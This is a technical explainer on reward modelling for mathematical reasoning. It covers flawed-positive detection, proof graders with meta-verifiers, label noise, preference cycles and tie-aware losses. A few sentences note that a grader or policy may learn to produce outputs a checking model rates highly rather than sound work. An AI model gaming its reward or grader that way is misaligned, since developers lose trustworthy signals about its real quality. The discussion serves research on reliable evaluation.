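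The small judge learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

R = R_outcome + R_process

- R_outcome is 1 if the judge's verdict, flawed or sound, matches the label, and −1 if it doesn't.
- R_process is −|t̂ − t\*| / n if the response is flawed and the judge says so, and 0 otherwise.

Here t̂ is the step where the judge places the first error, t\* is the step where the label places it, and n is the number of steps. Suppose a response has ten steps and its first error is at step 3. A judge that picks step 3 earns 1, one that picks step 5 earns 0.8, and one that calls the response error-free earns −1. If the response is error-free, the judge earns 1 for saying so and −1 for reporting an error.

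Early in training, the judge gains most by getting more verdicts right. Once most are right, it can improve mainly by locating errors more precisely. Small mistakes in the labels also have little effect under this formula. If the label is off by one step in a ten-step response, a judge that finds the true error loses only 0.1.

During the policy's training, the judge's verdict changes the reward for right answers. By default, a right answer with sound reasoning earns 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning (a flawed positive) earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. HRLAIF's mathematics prompt was meant to produce the same order, but here the gaps between the levels are fixed.

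#### Judges that find too many errors

To compare judges, Ding and colleagues built FlawedPositiveBench from ProcessBench solutions that human experts had already checked, using only those with correct final answers. Each judge is measured by *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, and *recall*, the share of flawed responses that it flags. *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low.

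| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.0% | 43.8% | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B, the trained judge | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 |

Ding and colleagues say that many models are over-critical, with high recall but low precision. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is the clearest case. It caught nearly every flawed response, but about three in ten of its flags were on sound ones. Not all weak judges fail this way, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct missed more than half of the flaws. (The paper also tests Qwen3-4B with thinking and prints an F1 of 82.0 for it, but the precision and recall beside that figure imply about 86.7.)

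When an over-critical judge's verdicts are turned into comparisons, it can rank one sound response above another for no good reason. Suppose a judge flags 98% of flawed responses and 20% of sound ones, independently. When it compares a flawed response with a sound one, it gets the order right 78% of the time, calls a tie 21% of the time and reverses the order 0.4% of the time. But when it compares two sound responses, it ranks one above the other 32% of the time. People would probably call such a pair a tie, so an accuracy figure that excludes pairs people call ties would miss these mistakes.

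Training raised the 4B judge's precision from 69.4% to 87.5%, and the judge still caught more than 91% of the flaws. It did slightly better than Qwen3-32B, which had supplied its labels. The three-way agreement rule probably helped, because it removed many cases where the larger model was inconsistent.

### Grading proofs

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to match, so the first stage of hybrid labelling has nothing to check. The grade has to come entirely from the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model to grade proofs on three levels:

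- **1:** complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified.
- **0.5:** sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details.
- **0:** fatal errors or severe gaps.

A proof that relies on a result from another paper must prove that result too, or it can't get a 1.

Unlike HRLAIF's flat deduction, this scale reflects how serious an error is. If Molly's problem asked for a full justification, dividing the percentage by 4 would probably earn a 0, because the whole solution depends on it. A stray remark that 25 is prime would probably earn a 0.5. HRLAIF's prompt deducts 3 points for either error. The grader still has to decide when an omission becomes severe. To set the standard by example, Shao and colleagues had mathematical experts score a sample of model-written proofs, drawn from a collection of 17,503 competition problems.

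The grader's first reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the grader's score, s is the expert's, and R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave 0.5, a grader that gives 0 or 1 earns half the reward.

Under this reward, a grader can earn full marks for giving a bad proof the right score even if it points to a flaw that isn't there. This is another flawed positive, but in the grading. Shao and colleagues dealt with it by training a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to read the proof and the grader's analysis and rate the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. They then multiplied the grader's reward by this rating.

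The meta-verifier checks only the faults that the grader reports. If the grader reports none, the instructions say to treat its analysis as reasonable even when the proof has obvious errors, because the score part of the reward already penalises missed faults. The extra check therefore targets over-critical grading. It raised the average quality rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier produced those ratings and had also been part of the grader's training reward, so the grader may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

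#### Combining several judgements

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure for combining many judgements:

1. The grader analyses each proof several times, independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and the majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score.
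4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

The second step is essential because it separates real flaws from invented ones, and repeated readings produce more of both. If a single reading has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw, eight independent readings have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, eight readings have a 34% chance of inventing at least one.

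This procedure produced all the labels for the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but don't give the rate of agreement.

Both this procedure and FAPO's three-way agreement rule work best when the judge's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge always marks unsimplified fractions as errors, three attempts will agree and the mistake will stay in the data. Both also discard disputed cases, which tend to be the hard ones, so the remaining labels will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

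### Noise in step labels

Step labels can also come from sampling, the method described earlier that scores a partial response by how often a model completes it correctly. Sampling needs no instructions about errors, but research from 2026 suggests that its labels are a noisy measure of whether a step is valid.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with those produced by a common rule, which counts a step as correct if at least one completion from it reaches the right answer. The two sets of labels matched between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the completions. The rule makes it easy for bad steps to pass. If a model has a 20% chance of recovering from an error in each completion, a bad step will be marked correct 83% of the time when eight completions are sampled.

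Bigger models didn't solve this, partly because they are better at recovering from a wrong step. Xie and colleagues had another language model look for completions that explicitly corrected the step, and counted those as failures. Agreement with people rose to between 67% and 71%, but the labels were still wrong on more than a quarter of steps.

They then trained a model on the corrected labels and repeatedly replaced any label that differed sharply from the model's own score. On ProcessBench, the average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated replacement. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with no such training, scored 61.9. Using a model's scores to decide which labels to replace can entrench the model's mistakes, but here it improved the results.

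Random variation adds more noise. If a partial response has a 50% chance of success, 16 completions will typically give an estimate anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore trained a model to output two numbers for each step, an estimated chance of success μ and a concentration κ that expresses how reliable the estimate is. The uncertainty is

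σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

For an estimate of 0.8, σ is 0.2 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Using the uncertainty to choose among 16 candidate solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard model, depending on the underlying model.

This approach handles random noise but not the difference between a step's chance of success and its validity. But the idea would transfer easily to AI labellers. HRLAIF's labeller gives a score of 7 without a confidence estimate, so developers can't set aside its doubtful grades.

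### Whether checking is easier than solving

Grading steps with an AI labeller is most attractive if checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is plausible for Molly's problem, where the labeller only has to confirm that 25 × 0.15 is 3.75 and that adding it to 25 makes sense. One error is enough to show that even a long solution is flawed.

Accepting a solution is harder than rejecting one, because every step has to pass. A judge that marks 1% of valid steps as wrong will reject about 40% of correct 50-step solutions if its mistakes are independent. This may be one reason judges are over-critical.

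Checking also gets harder as the problems do. Xie and colleagues list how often GPT-4o located the first error in flawed ProcessBench solutions and how often it accepted sound ones:

| Problems | Located the first error | Accepted a sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.0% | 91.2% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 54.4% | 76.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 58.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 45.2% | 65.6% |

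GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would do much better. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, because the step grades are least reliable on hard problems, where flawed positives are most common (see the previous section).

Shao and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on mathematics with rewards for correct final answers. These models often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. When a model wrote a proof and then assessed it in the same output, it tended to rate the proof correct, although a separate grader could easily find the errors. Evidently, a model that can solve a problem may still not check solutions carefully, at least its own.

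Checking steps is demanding for people too. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people spent over 500 hours labelling the steps in leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended maths problems. The paper tested 29 AI judges on the labelled steps, and apart from a few standouts, the open-source judges did worse than the closed ones.

Results are better for judges trained for the task. Ding and colleagues used their 4B judge to grade a policy eight times its size, and the policy improved. The judge wrote more than the policy did, at about 3,200 tokens (pieces of words) per response compared with 2,300. With a model that reasoned at length, the judge wrote less, at 3,800 tokens compared with 12,000. The judge had the reference answer and had learned from a larger model's labels, so these results don't test checking alone.

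Training also improved self-assessment. Shao and colleagues gave their proof-writing model 76% of its reward for the quality of the proof and 24% for assessing it accurately. A model that wrote a worthless proof could earn 0.24 by rating it correctly, but nothing by rating it perfect. After training, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete. Experts who assessed its proofs judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

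Confirming a specific fault seems to be easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues observed this with their meta-verifier, which also needed less training data. Developers can therefore improve a labeller's work by using one call to look for faults and another to test them. In HRLAIF, Li and colleagues instead use a single mathematics prompt, which requires GPT-3.5, without further training, to check two answers, find the errors in two solutions and choose two scores in one output. They acknowledge that their labeller can't check every detail of a response, and they expected that even switching to GPT-4, then the strongest model, would only partly solve the problem.

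## From grades to a partial order of responses

A reward model learns from comparisons, so developers have to use the labeller's grades to decide which response in a pair is better. Only some pairs get a winner, so the result is a *partial order*.

Write x ≻ y for "x is better than y". A *strict partial order* is a set of such verdicts that meets two conditions:

- No response is better than itself.
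- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. This property is known as transitivity.

Two responses can't each beat the other, because transitivity would then make each one better than itself. Unlike a *full order*, which has a winner for every pair, a partial order may leave some pairs without one.

A pair can lack a winner for two reasons. A *tie* is a judgement that the two responses are equally good. An *unordered pair* is one about which there is no judgement. This small diagram has one of each:

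```
    A
    ↓
  B = C
    ↓
  D ? E
```

Everything above an arrow beats everything below it, "=" marks a tie, and "?" marks an unordered pair. A tie lets you infer more than an unordered pair does. If a new response F beats B, it should also beat C, because B and C are tied. But if F beats D, you can't infer how F compares with E, because D and E are unordered.

### HRLAIF's ordering rule

In HRLAIF, Li and colleagues give each pair of responses to the same prompt a label of 1, 0 or −1. With g for the grade that the labeller gives to a right response's reasoning, the rule is:

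- label(x, y) = 1 if x is right and y is wrong, or if both are right and g(x) > g(y)
- label(x, y) = −1 if the same is true with x and y swapped
- label(x, y) = 0 if both are wrong, or if both are right and g(x) = g(y)

The printed formula leaves out right responses with equal grades, but 0 is the natural reading.

Here are five responses to the problem about Molly's 25-dollar haircut and 15% tip. The grades follow HRLAIF, which deducts 3 points for errors in the working.

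| | Response | Final answer | Process grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "25 × 0.15 = 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." | Right | 10 |
| B | "To work out a tip, divide the percentage by 4. 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75. 25 + 3.75 = 28.75." | Right | 7 |
| C | "25 × 0.15 = 3.25. 25 + 3.25 = 28.75." | Right | 7 |
| D | "25 × 0.15 = 3.75. The answer is 3.75." | Wrong | None |
| E | "25 × 0.15 = 3.25. 25 + 3.25 = 28.25." | Wrong | None |

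Five responses make ten pairs:

- The final answer decides six: A, B and C each beat D and E.
- The process grades decide two: A beats B and A beats C.
- Two pairs, B–C and D–E, carry no preference.

The pairs B–C and D–E both get a 0, but for different reasons. B and C are tied because the labeller graded them and found them equally sound. Nobody graded D and E, and Li and colleagues call that pair a tie too because the labeller can't order wrong answers sensibly. That makes the pair unordered, and D might well be the better response. Neither pair contributes to the loss in training.

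HRLAIF used nine responses per prompt, and the mix of pairs depends on how many of the nine are right:

| Right responses | Pairs decided by the answer | Pairs left to the process grades | Pairs of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

A prompt provides no comparisons if all nine responses are wrong. If all nine are right, every comparison depends on the labeller's view of the reasoning. The answer check is therefore most useful on problems of medium difficulty, where some responses are right and others wrong.

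### Cycles

If each response has one fixed grade, the rule always produces a strict partial order. We can give every wrong response the number 0 and every right response its grade, from 1 to 10. One response then beats another exactly when its number is higher, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

But HRLAIF's mathematics prompt scores two responses at a time. Each of nine responses takes part in eight pairs and can get a different score in each. Suppose the labeller scores A, B and C afresh every time:

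| Pair | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 and 7 | A |
| B and C | 8 and 7 | B |
| C and A | 9 and 8 | C |

The verdicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A form a *cycle*, and no reward model that gives each response a single number can fit all three. The three score gaps (A minus B, B minus C, C minus A) add up to zero, so at least one can't be positive. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three gaps are zero, at 0.693 per pair. From these three labels alone, the reward model would learn to give all three responses the same score, although only A is sound.

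Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, hold that some human preferences really are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their reward model gives each response a number and a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors can represent a cycle. With a small Gemma model, this raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 1.23 points over the Bradley–Terry model. But real cycles seem unlikely when responses are compared on the soundness of their reasoning. If A's argument is sounder than B's and B's is sounder than C's, a verdict that C's is sounder than A's is probably a mistake.

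Such mistakes were common with the labeller that HRLAIF used. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare three models' responses to everyday instructions, showing each pair in both orders. The three verdicts were inconsistent for 21–23% of instructions with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, compared with 4–8% with GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than a judge choosing at random, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the responses apart by quality, so its biases determined its verdicts.

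Later models do much better. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) had judges compare four responses per prompt and found at least one cycle in 5.0% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with the 62.5% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss. However, nine responses leave more room for cycles than four, and right answers to the same maths problem are often alike, which makes them hard to rank. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) found about 200% more inconsistency when the responses were close in quality. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

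Feng and colleagues attribute this to judges applying different standards to different pairs. A judge might prefer A to B for its rigour, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its layout. Having the judge write out its criteria first reduced violations of a consistent ranking by 11%.

If code sorts responses into right and wrong before grading, as in HRLAIF's multiple-choice procedure, cycles can form only among the right ones. Developers can handle the remaining cycles in several ways.

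**Dropping conflicting verdicts.** Liu and colleagues rank the responses roughly by wins minus losses, then discard any verdict that contradicts the ranking. Policies trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.6% when the cycles were left in and 51.0% when conflicting verdicts were reversed instead of dropped. These differences are small, given that scores varied by about a point between training runs. They are consistent with the idea behind HRLAIF's unordered pairs, that leaving out a label is safer than including a doubtful one.

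Grading each response once, on its own, makes preference cycles impossible, but it can order the responses differently than pairwise comparison would. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B's separate scores conflicted with its pairwise verdicts 23% of the time.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks all the correct responses to a geometry problem together. Only responses that pass an answer check go to the judge, which audits their steps and ranks them in a single list. The judge is instructed to give the same rank to equally correct solutions with similar reasoning. This is the closest recent parallel to HRLAIF's order. Because the ranking is a single list, it can't contain a cycle.

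Allowing ties also reduces cycles, because fewer strict preferences are left to conflict. But ties can produce other contradictions, and they caused most of the inconsistencies in the TrustJudge study. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. This would happen if its underlying scores were 8, 7.6 and 7.2 and it called any gap under half a point a tie. These verdicts are contradictory if a tie means that two responses are equal. If developers instead treat tied pairs as unordered, only A ≻ C is left, which is a valid strict partial order.

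### The mathematics prompt and wrong answers

Under HRLAIF's formula, D and E have a label of 0. The mathematics prompt doesn't guarantee this, because the labeller gives each response a single score, which is a base score for the result minus 3 points for any errors in the working.

D calculates correctly but stops at the tip, so the labeller might give it a base score of 4 and deduct nothing. E's total is only 50 cents off, so the labeller might give it a base score of 8 and deduct 3 for the bad multiplication. E would then rank above D, 5 to 4. The result is a *wrong-over-wrong pair*, in which one incorrect response ranks above another. The team wanted to keep these pairs out of the training data.

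Li and colleagues don't describe a later step that resets such pairs to 0. The formula therefore fits the multiple-choice procedure but may only approximate the mathematics labels.

A better fix would be to have the labeller report separately whether each final answer is right. Code can then apply the formula. A cut-off, such as treating every score below 6 as wrong, wouldn't be reliable, because the prompt doesn't tie the base scores to whether the answer is right.

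### Why the answer comes before the reasoning

Even when it works as intended, the rule puts every right response above every wrong one, however good the wrong one's reasoning is. Li and colleagues justify this briefly. Correctness is a primary part of helpfulness on such problems, and inaccurate labels would teach the model that accuracy doesn't matter. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

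1. People who ask a question with a definite answer mainly want that answer.
2. A wrong answer is nearly always a sign of bad reasoning as well.
3. A labeller can compare a final answer with a reference answer more reliably than it can grade the steps.
4. When the answer and the reasoning point in different directions, the label should follow whichever matters more and is easier to check.

The first premise is reasonable for Molly's haircut, but not for every task. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) covers questions about legal documents, where an answer the documents don't support is a liability even if it is correct. When the documents contain the answer, the method compares responses first on whether they attempt one, then on faithfulness to the documents, correctness and completeness, in that order. The first difference decides the pair, so a faithful but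 incorrect response beats a correct but unsupported one. The method also discards ties, which left 1,220 preference pairs out of 3,600 comparisons.

The second premise is true, as the ProcessBench results showed, but doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues similarly found that when a model chose the wrong one of two responses, the critique explaining its choice was almost always wrong too. But B and C also contain bad steps. If a right response and a wrong one are both flawed, the second premise gives no reason to prefer the right one.

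Most of the weight therefore falls on the third premise. A difficult case for the argument is a lucky guess set against a sound solution with one slip in the last line:

| | Response | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | "A haircut with a tip usually comes to a bit under 30 dollars, so 28.75." | Right |
| Late slip | "15% of 25 is 3.75, so the tip is 3.75. The total is 25 + 3.75 = 27.75." | Wrong |

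HRLAIF's rule ranks the guess above the second response. Most teachers would give the second response more credit, because its method is right and would probably work on the next problem.

Real responses can be just as lopsided. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, then gives the correct answer, x = 73, in the next line. *CAPO* (2025) includes a response that gets the core of a problem right but misses the answer by one in its final calculation. If both responded to the same problem, the rule would rank the first above the second.

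Cases as bad as the lucky guess may be rare. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 chains of thought that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven had an error in a supplementary claim, and another seven had a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. The sample is small, but it suggests that most flawed positives are much better than guesses.

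Rare mistakes may be acceptable if the alternative makes more of them. Consider pairs with one right and one wrong response, and judge the labels purely by whose reasoning is better. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the wrong response reasons better, and let *e* be how often the labeller picks the worse reasoning when it compares the steps. Putting the answer first mislabels a share *q* of the pairs, and letting the steps decide mislabels a share *e*. The answer should come first as long as

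*q* < *e*.

If *q* is 5% and the labeller errs on 20% of pairs, the answer is clearly a better guide than the reasoning. If the labeller erred on only 3% of pairs, the reasoning would be the better guide at the same *q*. For HRLAIF, the answer was the easy choice because GPT-3.5 disagreed with people on about 44% of maths pairs under basic labelling.

A defender of the rule can reply that this calculation ignores the fact that the final answer is the only part of a response checked against a known truth. A process grade is another model's judgement, and a policy can learn to write unsound steps that the labeller grades highly. Letting good grades lift a wrong answer above a right one would again reward polished mistakes, which hybrid labelling was meant to prevent.

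The reply is convincing for maths problems with many possible answers, where guesses rarely succeed. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, the other category where HRLAIF applies the rule, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The process grades help a little by ranking a lucky guess below any response that reaches the right answer by sound reasoning.

A more cautious rule would rank a right response above a wrong one only if its reasoning is at least as good. A lucky guess and a response whose reasoning is sound until a late slip would then be left unordered. But the labeller would have to grade the reasoning in wrong responses, which Li and colleagues didn't trust theirs to do.

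### Similar orders in other methods

*RESCUE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, also leaves wrong answers unranked. The paper applies its method to textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explains its choice. The fullest order puts a human-written explanation first, then model responses with the correct label, then those with incorrect labels. Responses within a group are not ranked. The team wanted to train only on the most clear-cut pairs, because even people struggle to choose between similar responses.

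They compared three partial orders with two full orders, using five responses per prompt. Unlike HRLAIF, Rescue trains the policy directly on the ranking, without a reward model. The accuracies below are averages over four sizes of training set:

| Training | Type of order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human responses only | None | 84.57% |
| Ranked by similarity to the human response | Full | 85.15% |
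| Ranked by GPT-3.5 | Full | 85.14% |
| Human responses first | Partial | 85.28% |
| Correct labels first | Partial | 86.34% |
| Human, then correct, then incorrect | Partial | 86.35% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that partial orders based on correct labels beat full orders. Most of the benefit probably came from checking answers against known labels rather than from leaving pairs unordered, which would explain the figures at least as well. The partial order that ignores labels is only 0.13 points ahead of the better full order, while the two that use known labels are more than a point ahead. GPT-3.5 was told to favour responses with correct labels but had to judge for itself which labels were correct.

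The benefit also shrank as the training set grew. With about 2,000 examples, putting correct labels first raised accuracy from 77.45% to 81.97%. With about 20,000, accuracy was 87.94% without this ordering and 87.97% with it.

Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, treat all wrong answers as equal and order the right ones by length, with the shortest first. Their aim is to stop models from reasoning at great length about easy problems. They compare every pair in a group of responses and add up the points:

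- A right response gains α points against a wrong one, which loses α.
- Of two right responses, the shorter gains β points and the longer loses β.
- Two wrong responses get nothing.

The team used α = 5 and β = 1. In the example about Molly, A and C are the same length, and B is the longest, so A and C score 11 each, B scores 8, and D and E score −15 each. Measuring length takes no judgement, so this order can't contain cycles. But it doesn't measure sound reasoning, because C, which has two errors that cancel, ties with A, the sound solution.

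Yang and colleagues also want the lowest possible score for a right response to exceed the highest possible score for a wrong one, even across different prompts. In a group of *N* responses with β = 1, a right response does worst when it is the longest and only one response is wrong, which gives it α − (*N* − 2). A wrong response does best when only one response is right, which gives it −α. The condition is therefore

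α − (*N* − 2) > −α, or α > (*N* − 2)/2.

With their groups of eight, α must exceed 3. HRLAIF doesn't need this condition because its reward model compares only responses to the same prompt.

On five maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote responses that were 30% shorter on average than those of a baseline without the length reward. Average accuracy was 49.8%, against 49.4% for the baseline. Yang and colleagues ran each training configuration only once, so the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

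*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) puts correct responses first and sorts them into bands by length. It then orders the responses within each band by a reward model's preferences, so small differences in length don't override quality.

*P2S* (2026) uses process scores in nearly the opposite way to HRLAIF. If any response in a group is correct, only the final answers count, so all correct responses are treated as equal, however good their reasoning is. *P2S* uses the process scores only when every response is wrong, a case in which HRLAIF's rule provides no comparisons.

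## What the reward model learns when pairs are left unordered

HRLAIF trains its reward model only on pairs with a winner, so anything the model learns about tied or unordered responses must come from other comparisons.

### HRLAIF's training loss

Li and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted easily when they shuffled all the pairs together, probably because each response appears in several pairs, so the same text recurs many times in one pass through the data. They put all the responses to a prompt in a single batch instead. The reward model scores each response once, and code then calculates the loss from the differences between scores. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so this takes nine forward passes instead of the 72 needed to score both responses in every pair separately.

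Write σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for the Bradley–Terry probability, and c(y) for the score of response y, limited to the range from −10 to 10. For a prompt with N pairs,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log σ(c(winner) − c(loser)) over the labelled pairs.

The printed formula has an average where this one has a sum, and it also divides by N, so it's unclear how much a prompt with few labelled pairs counts. A prompt with eight labelled pairs has about a quarter of the weight of one with 30 if the code divides by all 36 pairs, but the same weight if it divides by each prompt's number of labelled pairs.

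GPU memory limited the team to five responses per prompt, which make 10 pairs. The paper doesn't explain how they chose five of the nine.

Limiting scores to ±10 is called *clipping*. Other developers clip rewards during reinforcement learning to keep training stable. Li and colleagues built clipping into the reward model, so it also affects what the model learns. When labels are consistent, spreading the scores further apart always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss slightly, but clipping limits the gap between two scores to 20.

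Clipping can stop the reward model from learning from a pair. Suppose the limit is 10 and the model's unclipped scores for two responses are 12 and 11. Both become 10, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693. That loss would normally push the scores apart strongly, but a small change to either score leaves its clipped value at 10, so the gradient is zero and neither score moves. Scores beyond the limit stay there until training on other prompts happens to bring them back within it.

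### "No loss" is not a tie

Li and colleagues write that they keep an "equal label" among wrong responses, and that such pairs therefore produce no loss. But assigning an equal label and producing no loss are two different instructions. In the haircut example, the two wrong responses are D, which works out the tip correctly but stops at 3.75, and E, which multiplies wrongly and ends with 28.25. Let *d* be D's score minus E's.

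If the pair produces no loss, its gradient is 0 whatever *d* is, so the pair would not change the scores whether D scored 5 points above E or 5 points below.

An equal label would instead set a target. The simplest version tells the model that each response should win with probability one half:

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the derivative of log σ(−d) is −σ(d). The slope of the loss is therefore

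−½(1 − σ(d)) + ½σ(d) = σ(d) − ½.

When the score gap d is 2, σ(d) is 0.88 and the slope of the loss is 0.38, so training pulls the scores together. The slope is zero only when the scores are equal.

Developers sometimes pick a winner instead of leaving a pair unordered. If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the ordinary loss then pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.5, in a direction that may be arbitrary.

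For B and C, two right responses that the labeller graded equally, a target of one half fairly represents the labeller's judgement. The same target would be unjustified for D and E, because nobody judged them equal. If D is better, an equal label reduces a score difference that should exist. With no label, the difference depends on style, length and whatever else the reward model has learned. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the model's untrained ordering of wrong answers is better than chance.

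### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties because it divides all the probability between the two possible winners. Statisticians solved this problem for taste tests and similar comparisons long before language models existed.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

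- P(first wins) = σ(d − α)
- P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)
- P(tie) = 1 minus both of these

The threshold is often written as ν = e^α. If ν is 1, α is 0 and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from a different requirement. The odds of one item beating the other should be e^d, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. This gives

- P(first wins) = e^(d/2) / Z
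- P(second wins) = e^(−d/2) / Z
- P(tie) = 2ν / Z

where Z = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν, and ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With those settings, a gap of 2 gives these probabilities:

| Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
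|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.881 | None | 0.119 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 |
| Davidson | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |

When the label is a tie, the loss is −log P(tie), and both models pull the scores together. The strength of the pull differs a good deal:

| Gap | No loss | Target of one half | Rao–Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
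| 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

#### What happens if developers drop the ties

Ignoring ties also distorts the pairs that remain. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed the common practice of forcing people to choose. They assumed that judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they see no difference. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices learns the gap

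d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))],

which is always closer to zero than the true gap *d*. The error is never more than log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), or 0.51 when ν is 3.

HRLAIF drops its ties instead of splitting them at random, and the same kind of calculation shows that dropping them can have the opposite effect. For a true gap of 2, a Bradley–Terry model would learn:

| What developers do with ties | Judge follows Rao–Kupper | Judge follows Davidson |
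|---|---|---|
| Choose a winner at random | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Drop them | 2.80 | 2.00 |

A Rao–Kupper judge seldom picks the worse response, so dropping ties makes the better one seem to win almost every time. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties does no harm, because the remaining verdicts already follow the Bradley–Terry odds. An AI labeller that gives whole-number grades and ties responses with the same grade is probably closer to the Rao–Kupper judge.

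None of this changes which response scores higher, but the size of the gap still matters in reinforcement learning, which balances reward against a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point. If the gaps between correct responses are too large, training will focus the policy too much on small differences in reasoning.

### Experiments with tie-aware losses

Most of the experiments use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely the policy is to produce it than it was before training. The tie formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so they apply to DPO unchanged.

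Chen and colleagues tested them on translation and summarising. For translation from Chinese to English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained on the clear pairs alone or on both kinds, and measured the score gaps on new sentences. With the weakest of three penalties for leaving the starting policy, the average gaps and standard deviations were:

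| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
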